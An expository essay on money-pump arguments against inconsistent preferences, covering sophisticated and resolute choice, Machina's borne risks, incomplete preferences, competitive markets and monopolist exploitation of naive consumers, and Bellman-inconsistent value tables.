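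A small change to the story reverses this verdict. Suppose the chooser starts with a ticket for the last film, and a trader plans to offer each Saturday to exchange it for a ticket to that day's film. For a fee of 2, he will make no offers. The chooser could now see the last film for free by refusing every offer. It pays the fee anyway, because otherwise it would give up its ticket on the first Saturday for the film worth 3. It keeps the ticket it already had but loses the fee. The preferences and films are the same as before, but this trader charges to remove a temptation he created.

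The same scheme would work even on someone who foresees every swap of dated claims, although foresight does protect them from a trader who swaps the claims back and forth. If they own the $110 claim due on day 31, they will pay up to $5 on day 0 for a promise that nobody will offer them $100 for that claim on day 30.

Some philosophers object that the free option was never available, because an agent can't make its later self carry out the plan. Gustafsson answers, in discussing the Upfront Money Pump, that paying may well be the rational choice at the first offer. The argument is against the preferences, which are the only reason the drinker can't keep the first cup for free.

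Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to the people who pay, and compares an agent over time to a family with shared property. Suppose a wife prefers a boat to a caravan and a caravan to a piano, while her husband prefers a piano to a boat. A trader can give the wife a boat for the family's caravan, then the husband a piano for the boat, then the wife a caravan for the piano, charging a fee each time. The family loses money, but neither spouse has circular preferences or has made an unreasonable choice. Rabinowicz thinks that it is likewise desirable for a single agent to be well coordinated over time, but that rationality doesn't require it.

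Rabinowicz also describes a sure loss that seems to involve no irrationality. A gambler thinks there is a one in five chance of being brainwashed into giving some claim a probability of ½. The gambler's present probability for the claim, given that the brainwashing happens, is ¾. A bookmaker offers two bets that are fair at these probabilities. One costs 1 and pays 5 if the brainwashing happens. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing.

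If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker will pay the gambler 10 in return for a promise to pay 20 if the claim is true, which the gambler will then consider fair. Without the brainwashing, the gambler loses 1. With it, the gambler gains 4 on one bet and loses 5 on the other two together, a net loss of 1 whether or not the claim is true. Foresight doesn't help if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to every bet and will make the later offer even if the gambler turns down the early bets, because turning them down would only forfeit their bonuses. Yet it is sensible to distrust one's brainwashed self. Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational.

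Gustafsson objects to comparing an agent's successive selves with several people. In his pumps the agent's preferences stay the same, so its earlier and later selves want the same things and ought to be able to cooperate. Rabinowicz concedes that this casts doubt on the comparison. The objection has some force in the case of the coffee drinker, whose later selves have the same tastes, but none in the case of the film chooser, whose first self wants to wait and whose third self doesn't. The film chooser's fee looks more like the ordinary cost of dealing with someone whose aims differ from one's own. Strotz gave up interest to receive his salary over twelve months, and it would be odd to say that his employer exploited him. A trader who sets up the temptation himself does exploit the conflict, but his profit is poor evidence that either self has chosen badly.

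### What the pumps assume

The pumps differ in which choosers they catch:

| Pump | Myopic chooser pays? | Sophisticated chooser pays? | Must a sophisticated chooser trust itself after an irrational choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee swaps that stop after a refusal | yes | no | – |
| Coffee swaps that the trader repeats after a refusal | yes | yes | yes |
| Upfront Money Pump | no | yes | no |
| $10 to cancel the cash offer | no | yes | no |
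| 0.5 for a commitment to take 10 | no | yes | no |

All the pumps that work on sophisticated choosers require the chooser to know the whole tree in advance. In the last three pumps, the chooser pays because of this knowledge, since nobody would pay $10 to cancel an offer they had never heard of. The chooser must also believe that the trader will go through with the later offers. The buyer of the $4,000 ticket is believable because he would be paying $3,000 for something worth $3,200 on average. A trader who threatened to hand over 12 in exchange for 10 would lose money if he did it, so a careful agent might not believe him.

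The chooser must also be willing to pay some small amount for what they prefer, and in Gustafsson's pumps their preferences must not change along the way. But the situation only has to be possible. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, since whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck. The argument therefore doesn't predict that people with such preferences will lose money, and someone who will never meet a trader who could exploit them may have no practical reason to change their preferences.

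Separability is the most disputed assumption. When we worked backward, we assumed that a drinker facing the three-lump offer would only compare three lumps with one, ignoring the offers already refused and any plan to refuse them all. We also assumed that the ticket holder would take the $3,000 even after deciding to keep the ticket. If either of them could follow an earlier plan when making the later choice, they could refuse every offer, including the first, and pay nothing.

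## Can an agent escape by sticking to its plan?

The owner of the $4,000 ticket could save the $10 by refusing both of the trader's offers and keeping the gamble it wanted at the start. But after a successful first draw, it would rather have the cash. It can keep the ticket only if its choice depends on the past as well as on what could still happen.

### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1980s that only what lies ahead should count in a decision, and that expected utility theory follows almost entirely from this idea. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. His example, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is a man ordering a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra cost seems small. If he already had the car, he would never pay that much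 for a radio. He could have foreseen the regret by considering the same choice in a different order.

Hammond looks for a rule of behaviour that covers every finite decision tree and meets two demands:

- At any point in a tree, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- The outcomes the agent ends up with depend only on which outcomes the tree makes available, and not on how the tree arranges the choices.

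The ticket owner can't meet both demands. Without the $10 offer, its tree gives a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The first demand requires it to take the $3,000 there, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 overall. Its other plan gives it a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, which it would prefer in a single choice between the two plans, so the second demand requires it to end up with that gamble instead. A tree like this can be built for any two gambles mixed with any third, so an agent that meets both demands must satisfy independence.

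A similar tree rules out the coffee drinker's circular preferences. Suppose the drinker would choose one lump from the full list of three cups. In the tree, they first choose between two lumps and moving on. If they move on, they choose between one lump and three. They would take three, so they never end up with one, although the same three cups are available. We can build such a tree for whichever cup they pick from the list.

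Hammond proves that an agent can meet both demands if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and a related principle for events without given probabilities. Continuity has to be assumed separately.

Hammond expects that agents will typically revise their plans, but he considers this irrelevant because only the moves they actually make have consequences. In his framework, the agent makes a fresh plan at every point and takes the first step of that plan. An agent that keeps to an old plan *because* it made that plan earlier has therefore already rejected the first demand.

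### What each chooser gives up

In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of the book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen argues that Hammond's principle is closely related to four separate conditions:

- Simple reduction: if the agent makes a single choice at the start, it ranks plans by the probabilities they give to each outcome.
- Coincidence of forms: the agent chooses the same plan whether it fixes everything at the start or decides step by step.
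- Dynamic consistency: at each later point, the agent still accepts what remains of the plans it accepted at the start.
- Separability: at each later point, the agent chooses as if the problem began there.

An agent that violates independence must give up at least one of them. The choosers from earlier sections give up different ones when they own the ticket:

| Chooser | What it does | What it gets | What it gives up |
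|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | refuses to pay, then takes the cash | 25% chance of $3,000 | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | pays the $10 | 20% chance of $4,000, minus $10 | coincidence of forms |
| Resolute | refuses both offers | 20% chance of $4,000 | separability |

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, uses a similar breakdown to defend agents who don't maximise expected utility. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and it judges only by what lies ahead and multiplies probabilities in the usual way, it is dynamically consistent exactly when it satisfies independence. Etchart-Vincent points out that an agent that violates independence can stay consistent if it stops judging only by what lies ahead or stops multiplying the probabilities, though critics often conclude otherwise.

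The economist Uzi Segal explored the case of an agent that doesn't treat a 25 per cent chance followed by an 80 per cent chance as a single 20 per cent chance. It might instead value the ticket one draw at a time. Since it prefers $3,000 to the ticket's value after the first draw, it would then welcome the trader's cash offer from the start and have no reason to pay the $10. Etchart-Vincent thinks this escape is rational and fits the evidence that people often fail to combine probabilities correctly, but considers the calculations awkward.

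Etchart-Vincent defines dynamic consistency more strictly than McClennen. An agent is dynamically consistent only if it makes the same choices step by step as it would if it could fix them all at the start. By this definition, the sophisticated chooser is dynamically inconsistent too, even though it never departs from the plan it adopts.

### Risks already borne

Mark Machina proposed in 1989 that an agent should keep counting the risks it has already faced. Lotito explains that Machina regards such a risk as "borne", as a meal is eaten, and not as irrelevant. After the first draw succeeds, the ticket owner still counts the 75 per cent chance of nothing that it has survived when it compares the cash with the ticket. It therefore treats taking the cash as part of a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, which it values at $900, and keeping the ticket as part of a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, which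 it values at $1,040. It keeps the ticket, and because it foresees this, it doesn't pay the $10.

Howard Raiffa discussed the Allais preferences using an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, which shows how much this requires. An agent that draws a white ball can choose between $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, an agent with the Allais preferences plans to take the sure million if an orange ball would pay $1 million, but to gamble if an orange ball would pay nothing. Machina's agent carries out its plan in either case. Two such agents who have drawn white balls therefore have identical options and prospects, but they will choose differently if an orange ball would have paid one of them $1 million and the other nothing.

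Machina's best-known defence of this is a story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it but prefers tossing a coin to picking one. Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

Gustafsson argues that the mother's preferences, though they seem reasonable, don't show what Machina needs them to show. She cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. Once we describe the outcomes fully, she is judging only by what lies ahead. The ticket owner has no comparable reason to care about a losing draw that didn't happen. Machina also points out that past consumption can affect what people want now. Gustafsson accepts this but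 replies that it doesn't show that options someone passed up should matter.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) defends an assumption called Learning Elimination, which Machina's agent violates. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500, and you learn that it was 5 or 18. Under Learning Elimination, you can now compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay for those two numbers. Elga and Gustafsson note that many theories that reject or weaken Savage's version of independence are compatible with this assumption.

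They use it against people who prefer known odds. Suppose someone would rather bet on heads with a fair coin than on red from an urn of unknown composition, and would also rather bet on tails than on black. This person will soon learn whether the results match, meaning heads and red or tails and black. If the results match, bets on heads and red pay the same, and so do bets on tails and black. If they don't match, bets on red and tails pay the same, and so do bets on black and heads.

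Given a mismatch, the person either likes red at least as much as heads or likes heads at least as much as red. In the first case, they will be willing to swap the heads bet for the red bet whatever they learn, although they now strictly prefer heads. In the second, the same happens with tails and black. Elga and Gustafsson argue that an agent who foresees such a reversal is open to a money pump. Machina's agent escapes because it can still distinguish two bets that would have paid differently in a case it has ruled out. Raiffa's urn also raises the question of whether that is reasonable, and Learning Elimination seems the more natural answer.

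### What becomes of Bellman's principle

Bellman's principle fails if we describe the state after a successful first draw only as owning a ticket with an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The rest of the best plan is to keep the ticket, but an agent starting from that state would take the cash.

For Machina's agent, the state also includes the 75 per cent chance of nothing. The principle of optimality then holds, but it becomes nearly trivial. The agent values each continuation by the value of the whole plan it belongs to, so the remainder of a best plan must also be best by that measure.

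The agent may also be unable to use backward induction, the shortcut that made the principle useful. Suppose the agent also had a choice to make after a failed first draw. Its best choice after a success would then depend on what it would have done after a failure, and vice versa, so it couldn't solve either choice first and would have to compare whole plans. Etchart-Vincent considers this a serious practical drawback, though researchers have proposed ways to reduce the work. In some cases a short summary of the past is enough, as with the coin agent that only had to remember its target of 10.

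A resolute chooser's state includes its adopted plan, and whether the principle of optimality holds depends on how the plan affects the agent's preferences. If the agent still prefers the cash but doesn't take it, the rest of the plan is not optimal by its current preferences, so the principle still fails. If having the plan makes the agent want to keep the ticket, the principle holds, but then the agent cares about something besides money and probabilities.

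### Acting against one's preferences

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and argues that none of them answers the money-pump arguments. In the most literal version, the agent follows its plan even though it now prefers not to. The coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump would refuse every offer, including the three lumps they would rather have, and keep their cup for free. Gustafsson objects that the drinker's preferences already reflect everything they care about, so acting against them is irrational.

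McClennen's defence is pragmatic. He regards an agent's earlier and later selves as partners who can all gain by cooperating. In the ticket example, the self after a successful first draw benefits from being resolute, because otherwise the earlier self would have paid the $10. Under the values we assumed, it now has a ticket worth $2,800 to it instead of $2,790.

Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer applies when the agent has to choose. After the first draw, the agent is choosing between $3,000 in cash and a ticket worth $2,800, not between being resolute and having paid the $10. McClennen could answer that an agent who reasons this way will never get the benefit of being resolute, since its earlier self will foresee the choice and pay. Both points are correct. Gustafsson and McClennen disagree about whether a rational agent should judge each act separately or judge the way of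 choosing that produces it.

The defence also covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because McClennen requires that both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit. The chooser who could swap $100 on day 30 for $110 on day 31 refuses the swap if it can't be resolute, and so has $100 on day 30. If it is resolute, it makes the swap and keeps the claim to $110, which is worth only $55 to its day-30 self. The day-30 self is worse off under the plan, so McClennen's argument gives it no reason to keep to it.

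An agent may also be unable to decide to be resolute at all. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers you a fortune if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money even if you don't drink it. Since you know you will have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Jon Elster similarly compared resolve to sleep, which people can't bring about just by trying.

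Etchart-Vincent finds these doubts too strong and cites the psychologist George Ainslie, who observed that people make private rules for themselves. Breaking such a rule once sets a precedent, so giving in to any one temptation puts the whole rule at risk. This explains well how someone stays sober, but it doesn't justify acting against one's preferences. If giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow, a person who takes that into account may prefer to resist today. The explanation also offers little help to someone who will meet the trader only once. The few experiments available to Etchart-Vincent suggested that people mostly judge by what lies ahead and break their plans.

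### Changing preferences or removing options

An agent could also revise its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that it no longer wants to deviate. As before, Gustafsson counts the need for this revision against the original preferences.

He also argues that revising one's preferences is an extra option that the original tree doesn't contain. If we add that option, we can also make it take effort. Suppose the ticket owner could make itself want to keep the ticket, but only through an effort it would pay $50 to avoid. It would pay the trader $10 instead. Someone who can revise their preferences effortlessly might never face such a case, but Gustafsson's argument only requires the case to be possible.

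Gustafsson argues that people can have a preference between two options before comparing them, because their preference depends on how they would rank the options if they did compare them. This is a reply to the possible objection that people often have no view about two options until they have to choose, so forming a preference at that point is not a revision.

In another version, an agent that adopts a plan becomes unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of planning, since people can break their plans. An agent may have a device that binds it to its plan, but this is again an extra option, and it may be expensive.

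Ulysses illustrates the difference between resolve and precommitment. He could have sailed towards the Sirens and wrecked his ship, avoided their coast, or listened for a while and left by willpower. Instead he had his crew tie him to the mast. Etchart-Vincent says only the man who leaves by willpower is truly resolute. Someone who needs a rope, a clinic or a contract to stick to a plan may have to pay for it, so whoever sells it can still profit.

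### Caring about the plan

An agent might keep its ordinary preferences but also have a second-order preference for sticking to its plan, which determines what it does. Gustafsson replies that if this second-order preference affects the agent's choices, it is one of the agent's overall preferences, which are the ones the axioms govern.

We can include whether the agent kept their plan in the description of each outcome. At the last offer, the coffee drinker chooses between "one lump, having kept my plan" and "three lumps, having broken it", and may prefer the first. Gustafsson asks why they would care about having kept the plan. They preferred three lumps to one even when they made it, their reasons for making it no longer apply, and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

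Gustafsson also doesn't think it is rational to care about not being money-pumped for its own sake. Once the drinker has traded away the original cup, it is a sunk cost. The first offer in the Upfront Money Pump is harder for him, because nothing is sunk yet. He argues that if the drinker refuses it, they can no longer be pumped, so they will follow their ordinary preferences again and take two lumps. On his view, they never had a rational way to keep the original cup for free, and should regard it as already lost.

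This is his most disputable objection. He admits that it restricts what people may rationally want, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. People value keeping their word to others, and someone who also values keeping their own resolutions doesn't seem obviously confused. But such a person is a poor counterexample to the axioms, because their preferences may not be circular or violate independence once the outcomes include everything they care about.

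### Remembering what one turned down

In the mildest version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This can't help the coffee drinker or the ticket owner, because they prefer to deviate. It matters for agents with incomplete preferences, who sometimes neither prefer one option to another nor consider them equally good.

Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't give them one. They own the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but if they accept both, they lose a dollar.

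The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that they can avoid this by remembering the options they turned down and never choosing anything they like less than one of those. Once they have given up the egg, they won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so they keep the album.

If the agent has foresight and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never requires it to act against those preferences. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned down X to choose between two worse options.

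Gustafsson's discussion of the Conservative Approach offers the strongest reply. Suppose the owner plans to keep the egg, refuses a free swap for the album, and then gets an offer of the album for a dollar. They have no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Their only reason for not planning to buy the album was that they could have had it for free, and now they can't. Gustafsson therefore sees nothing irrational in accepting. If rationality doesn't require the Conservative Approach, a rational agent with incomplete preferences may still lose the dollar.

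This doesn't show that anyone who follows the policy makes a mistake. Gustafsson asks whether incomplete preferences are rational, while Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete ones. For Thornley's purpose, it is enough that a capable agent *can* protect itself without acting against its preferences, since it then doesn't need to complete them.

An agent that follows such a policy might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. The policy's defenders call this worry trammelling. *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* answers that an agent with several acceptable plans may follow any of them. Its later choices can look like strict preferences even though it didn't have to make them. One commenter on the post tentatively objects that this defines trammelling wrongly, so the resulting proof isn't useful.

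Thornley also argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else suffer avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows which preferences amount to maximising expected utility, but it has nothing to do with losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they need further assumptions, and Gustafsson's arguments for the full set of axioms rely on completeness. But his basic pump against violations of independence doesn't need completeness. The ticket owner has a definite preference at every step, so Thornley's policy wouldn't prevent the $10 loss.

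### Safe and opportunist without being consistent

An agent could avoid every pump by refusing all trades, but it would miss many good ones. In *On Money Pumps*, Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden therefore defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of "maximal opportunism". They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

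To recover an agent that chooses according to a single ranking and satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle, they had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism. Anyone who uses money pumps to defend the standard assumptions therefore has to justify more than the wish to avoid losses and take opportunities.

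## Do competitive markets exploit inconsistent choosers?

None of the traders in these pumps had a rival. The one who dealt in dated claims could take almost $50 out of $100 because the chooser had nobody else to trade with. Laibson and Yariv proved that competition would protect such a chooser.

They allow consumers to have preferences that change from one date to the next, and any beliefs, however wrong, about what they will do later. The main restriction is that preferences must be time-separable. Each self adds up a separate utility for each date, so the value of eating more tomorrow doesn't depend on how much the consumer ate today. All consumers trade at the same prices, which balance supply and demand, and everyone does what seems best given their beliefs.

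Laibson and Yariv define a Dutch book as a sequence of trades that strictly reduces a consumer's endowment, meaning the goods or claims the consumer started with. They prove that no consumer takes part in a Dutch book in a competitive equilibrium.

### Why common prices protect the consumer

At common prices, a consumer can only exchange a bundle for another with the same market value, so trades don't change the bundle's value, however many or foolish they are. A bundle with less of one thing and no more of anything else would be worth less, so the consumer couldn't end up with it without throwing something away.

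With time-separable preferences, a self has no reason to do that, because it can immediately consume anything it has to spare without affecting how later selves divide what they inherit.

Selden and Wei describe an example in which Laibson and Yariv drop this restriction. The first self cares only about consumption at date 3, and the second self's utility is

$$\ln(c_1 + \alpha c_2 + c_3) + c_2$$

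where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are consumption at the three dates. Suppose α is ½, every price is 1 and the consumer's wealth is 0.8. If the first self passes on all of it, the second self spends 0.6 at date 2 and leaves 0.2 for date 3. If the first self throws away 0.3 and passes on 0.5, the second self leaves all 0.5 for date 3. Consuming the 0.3 at date 1 instead would backfire, because the second self would then spend everything at date 2. The first self therefore does best by destroying wealth, even though it predicts its later choices perfectly.

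The theorem also requires consumers to predict future prices correctly, although they may mispredict their own future behavior. Anyone who sells a claim and has to buy it back after an unexpected price rise can end up with less, whatever their preferences.

Some ways of choosing also fall outside the theorem because they aren't based on preferences over consumption. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) consider people who buy a lottery if one earlier buyer they observe had a good experience with it. They show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in a worthless asset.

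### The dated claims with competing traders

Suppose the market interest rate is 0.1 per cent a day, so $100 on day 30 exchanges for $100.10 on day 31. In the original pump, the trader gave the chooser a claim to $110 on day 31 and took it back on day 30 for $100, less a fee. With competition, another buyer would pay about $109.89 for that claim on day 30. The chooser would sell to that buyer, and the first trader would have to pay the $110 on day 31. A trader who foresees this can't afford to promise the $110.

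Traders can afford to offer $100.10. If one charges $1 for the swap, another can charge 50 cents and still profit, and so on until the fee disappears.

The chooser still swaps on day 0 and swaps back on day 30. It has made two pointless trades, but it has the same $100 it would have had without them. (If traders also bought claims for cash on day 0, the chooser would sell its claim immediately, and the reversal would never arise.)

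Laibson makes the same comparison for the agent who started with 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption for three days and lost some of each to a single trader. If competing traders exchange a unit of consumption on one day for a unit on another, the agent trades for 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the first day. On the second day it trades back to 2 and 1 for the remaining days, so it loses nothing.

### Small trading costs

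In a 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv also considered transaction costs. They found that trades that leave someone strictly worse off are impossible without these costs, except in special cases. When there are transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only if agents mispredict their own behaviour.

For example, suppose each swap of the dated claims costs 2 cents in paperwork. On day 0, the chooser gives later money half weight, so it values the extra 10 cents at 5 cents and pays the 2 cents to swap. On day 30, it pays another 2 cents to swap back. It now has its original $100 and is 4 cents poorer, although no trader has made a profit. A chooser who foresaw the second swap would refuse the first.

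The loss is small because the first swap has to look worth its cost to the naive chooser. If the paperwork cost more than 5 cents, the chooser wouldn't make it.

### Bad outcomes without a Dutch book

A consumer can keep the full market value of an endowment and still end up with a plan that an earlier self considers poor. In one of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated consumer with logarithmic utility gives each later day half the weight of the current one and starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days. After trading at one-for-one prices, the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so there is no Dutch book, but all three selves would have preferred the original endowment.

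The first self trades because it can't make the second self keep the endowment. If it left the second self 2 and 1.5, the second self would trade them for about 2.33 and 1.17. The first self expects this imbalance and prefers to consume more on the first day.

The first self could avoid this by buying a commitment, but Laibson notes that the commitment would fail if a third party could undo it. An irreversible contract is also risky for someone who may have made a mistake.

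Lenders can also design contracts around a borrower's mistaken predictions. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, study competing lenders whose contracts can offer several repayment options and bar the borrower from dealing with other lenders later. The borrower chooses among the options when the first payment is due, and by then gives the later payment less weight than when signing.

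Suppose the interest rate is zero and repaying an amount x in one period causes the borrower x²/2 of discomfort. When the first payment is due, the borrower gives the discomfort of the later payment only half weight. A sophisticated borrower takes a loan of 2 and commits to two payments of 1. At signing, the borrower gives both payments full weight, so the loan is worth 2 − ½ − ½ = 1.

A naive borrower gets a loan of 3 and can repay it with a single early payment of about 1.73, which seems generous, or by paying 1 early and 2 later. At signing, the borrower expects to make the single payment. When it is due, both options seem to cost 1.5, so the lender can use a tiny concession to get the borrower to pay 1 and then 2 instead. The lender breaks even, and the loan is worth only 3 − ½ − 2 = ½ to the borrower by the original weights.

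A borrower who overestimates their self-control even slightly would accept the same contract. They could escape if another lender advanced them the 1.73 when the first payment was due, but the original lender can block this with a penalty for refinancing. If lenders could charge only a single interest rate for moving repayment between periods, slightly naive borrowers would do almost as well as sophisticated ones.

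### What restrains a monopolist

A monopolist can set different terms for different customers, so the argument from common prices no longer applies. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, Balzer and Young (2026) model a monopolist who can put any set of options into a contract. Consumers choose a contract by their long-run preferences but later choose among its options by their short-run preferences, which only sophisticated consumers foresee.

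Suppose a full evening of gambling seems worth 1 to a consumer at the time, is worth nothing in the long run, and costs the casino ½ to provide. For part of an evening, these amounts shrink in proportion. The casino offers free membership and charges members 1 for a full evening. A naive consumer joins, expecting never to play, but then finds the evening just worth its price, plays, and ends up 1 worse off by their long-run preferences. A sophisticated consumer does not gamble and neither gains nor loses.

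In general, this monopolist sells sophisticated consumers the amount that is best in the long run, but at a price that takes all the benefit. Sophisticated consumers are left with zero utility even if the product is useful, such as a course of exercise, while naive consumers usually end up below zero. Balzer and Young cite Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's finding that health-club members paid over $17 per visit when they could have bought a pass for $10 a visit.

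So far, the monopolist has no reason to hold back. Balzer and Young then allow consumers to become sophisticated by spending time and effort on understanding a contract. Consumers do so if this costs them less than x, the long-run loss from staying naive. Balzer and Young call x the depth of exploitation. If F(x) is the share of consumers who become sophisticated, the monopolist chooses x to maximise

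$$[1 - F(x)]\,[x - L(x)]$$

Here L(x) is the value lost because naive consumers consume the wrong amount. The second bracket is how much more profit the firm makes from a naive customer than from a sophisticated one. A larger x usually raises this extra profit up to a point, but leaves fewer naive customers.

The casino imposes a loss of x by selling a fraction x of an evening at a price of x. This costs it x/2, so its extra profit is also x/2. If nobody could become sophisticated, it would choose x = 1. Suppose instead that a share (1 − x)² of consumers would need to spend more than x to become sophisticated. The casino then maximises (1 − x)² × x/2 by choosing x = ⅓. It limits members to a third of an evening so that more of them stay naive, which also reduces the harm to those who stay naive. Balzer and Young prove that the threat of sophistication never deepens exploitation or eliminates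 it.

Balzer and Young acknowledge that it may seem odd for consumers who are unaware of their inconsistency to correctly judge the benefit of discovering it. They suggest that people may know they are prone to such mistakes in general, or that experience and advice gradually have the same effect.

### When competition deepens exploitation

If consumers can't become sophisticated, competition between casinos helps them. Competing casinos offer naive members a joining bonus of ½ and still charge 1 for a full evening. Members expect to keep the bonus, but they play and lose ½ overall, instead of the 1 they would lose to a monopolist.

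If consumers can become sophisticated, however, the monopolist's members lose only ⅓, so competition makes exploitation worse. A competing casino can't protect its members by limiting them to a third of an evening. It would earn only ⅙ from each of them before paying the bonus, so it could offer a bonus of only ⅙, and naive consumers would instead join a casino that offered ½.

The share of naive consumers falls from 4/9 to ¼ because more people spend effort protecting themselves from a worse contract, not because education has succeeded. Counting that effort, the average consumer's loss rises from about 0.23 to 0.29. Balzer and Young find that competition is more likely to benefit consumers when the product is something they use too little, such as exercise, than when it is a temptation such as gambling.

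Firms may also make a profit despite competition. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, consider products with hidden fees. Competition should force firms to return the fees to customers through lower initial prices. But if the initial price falls far enough, people who don't want the product will sign up just for the money and avoid the fees. Firms therefore stop cutting the price and keep some of the profit. In the same way, people who are never tempted to gamble could join a casino just for the bonus.

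Information about individual customers can make exploitation more wasteful. Heidhues and Koszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, find that a firm that knows a consumer is naive is more willing to create waste to exploit them, whether or not it has competitors.

### What the absence of pumps shows

Laibson describes two ways economists use money pumps to dismiss unusual preferences. Some argue that people with such preferences would go bankrupt and so have little influence on the economy. Others argue that the preferences must be rare because we rarely see people impoverish themselves through such trades.

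But in a competitive market without trading costs, the chooser with the $100 claim keeps all of it, although its preferences still reverse. Laibson and Yariv point out that we therefore can't infer from the absence of Dutch books whether consumers have consistent preferences. An agent's vulnerability depends on its preferences, its ability to predict its own choices, and where it trades.

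## Which trades lose money for an agent with Bellman-inconsistent value estimates?

The grower with the notebook has consistent preferences, but she writes 14 for sound apples when the auction pays 20. Whether a trader can profit from an error like this depends on how the grower uses her numbers.

Programmers would call the notebook a cache, a store of answers that saves working them out again. We can find errors in it locally. The grower can see that 14 is wrong by comparing it with the 20 from the auction, without looking at any other entry. In a problem with a last step, if every entry passes this kind of test, every entry is correct.

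### What local checks can show

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a forum post, uses the same local equations to study an agent's behaviour. Its setting is deterministic, and the agent's only reward is the value of the final state.

Suppose a robot can drive from any of three rooms to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as each of the other rooms, and the same applies to staying in either of those. The robot's policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

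More generally, suppose that at some step an agent could move to X or Y from either of two states, and it picks X from one and Y from the other. If its policy is optimal, X and Y have the same value, and so do the final states it reaches from them. If these equalities link every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states are equally good. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, which we can rank by which ones the agent chooses over others. This ranking can't contain a cycle, because the groups in a cycle would have to be equal in value and would already be linked. If we assign higher values to higher-ranked groups, the policy is optimal for those unequal values.

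The theorem depends on there being no rewards along the way. If we could choose those rewards freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding the agent enough for whatever it does. We could also make any value table satisfy the Bellman equation, by setting

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Every action at s, including the best one, is then worth exactly V(s). The grower's notebook would be consistent if, among other changes, the auction paid 14 and storage cost 0.1 instead of 1. An estimate is therefore inconsistent only relative to particular rewards.

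*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out that its argument involves no traders, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would try to pump the agent. One commenter objects that the theorem assumes outcomes have values, while coherence theorems usually need Dutch books to derive those values from preferences. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that are unsure which state they are in. It shows only that some policies fail to serve any goal of this kind, not that someone can take the agent's money.

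### Swapping by one fixed table

Suppose an agent assigns a value V(x) to everything it might hold, and swaps x for y whenever V(y) − V(x) is more than the fee. If the grower values bruised apples at 4, a shop voucher at 8 and sound apples at 14, she would pay up to 4 to swap the bruised apples for the voucher and up to 6 to swap the voucher for the sound apples. She would want at least 10 to go back to bruised apples, so a trader could collect at most 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 over the whole loop.

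The same is true of any table and any loop:

$$[V(y)-V(x)] + [V(z)-V(y)] + [V(x)-V(z)] = 0.$$

If she had written 1,000 for sound apples, she would pay far more to get them, but she would also demand that much more to give them up. However large her Bellman error, no trader could make money from her through a series of trades that returned her to the goods she started with. Alex was vulnerable to such trades because no table of values can represent a circular ranking.

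But the table must stay the same throughout. The chooser with dated claims effectively used one table on day 0 and another on day 30, so the differences for its two swaps didn't cancel.

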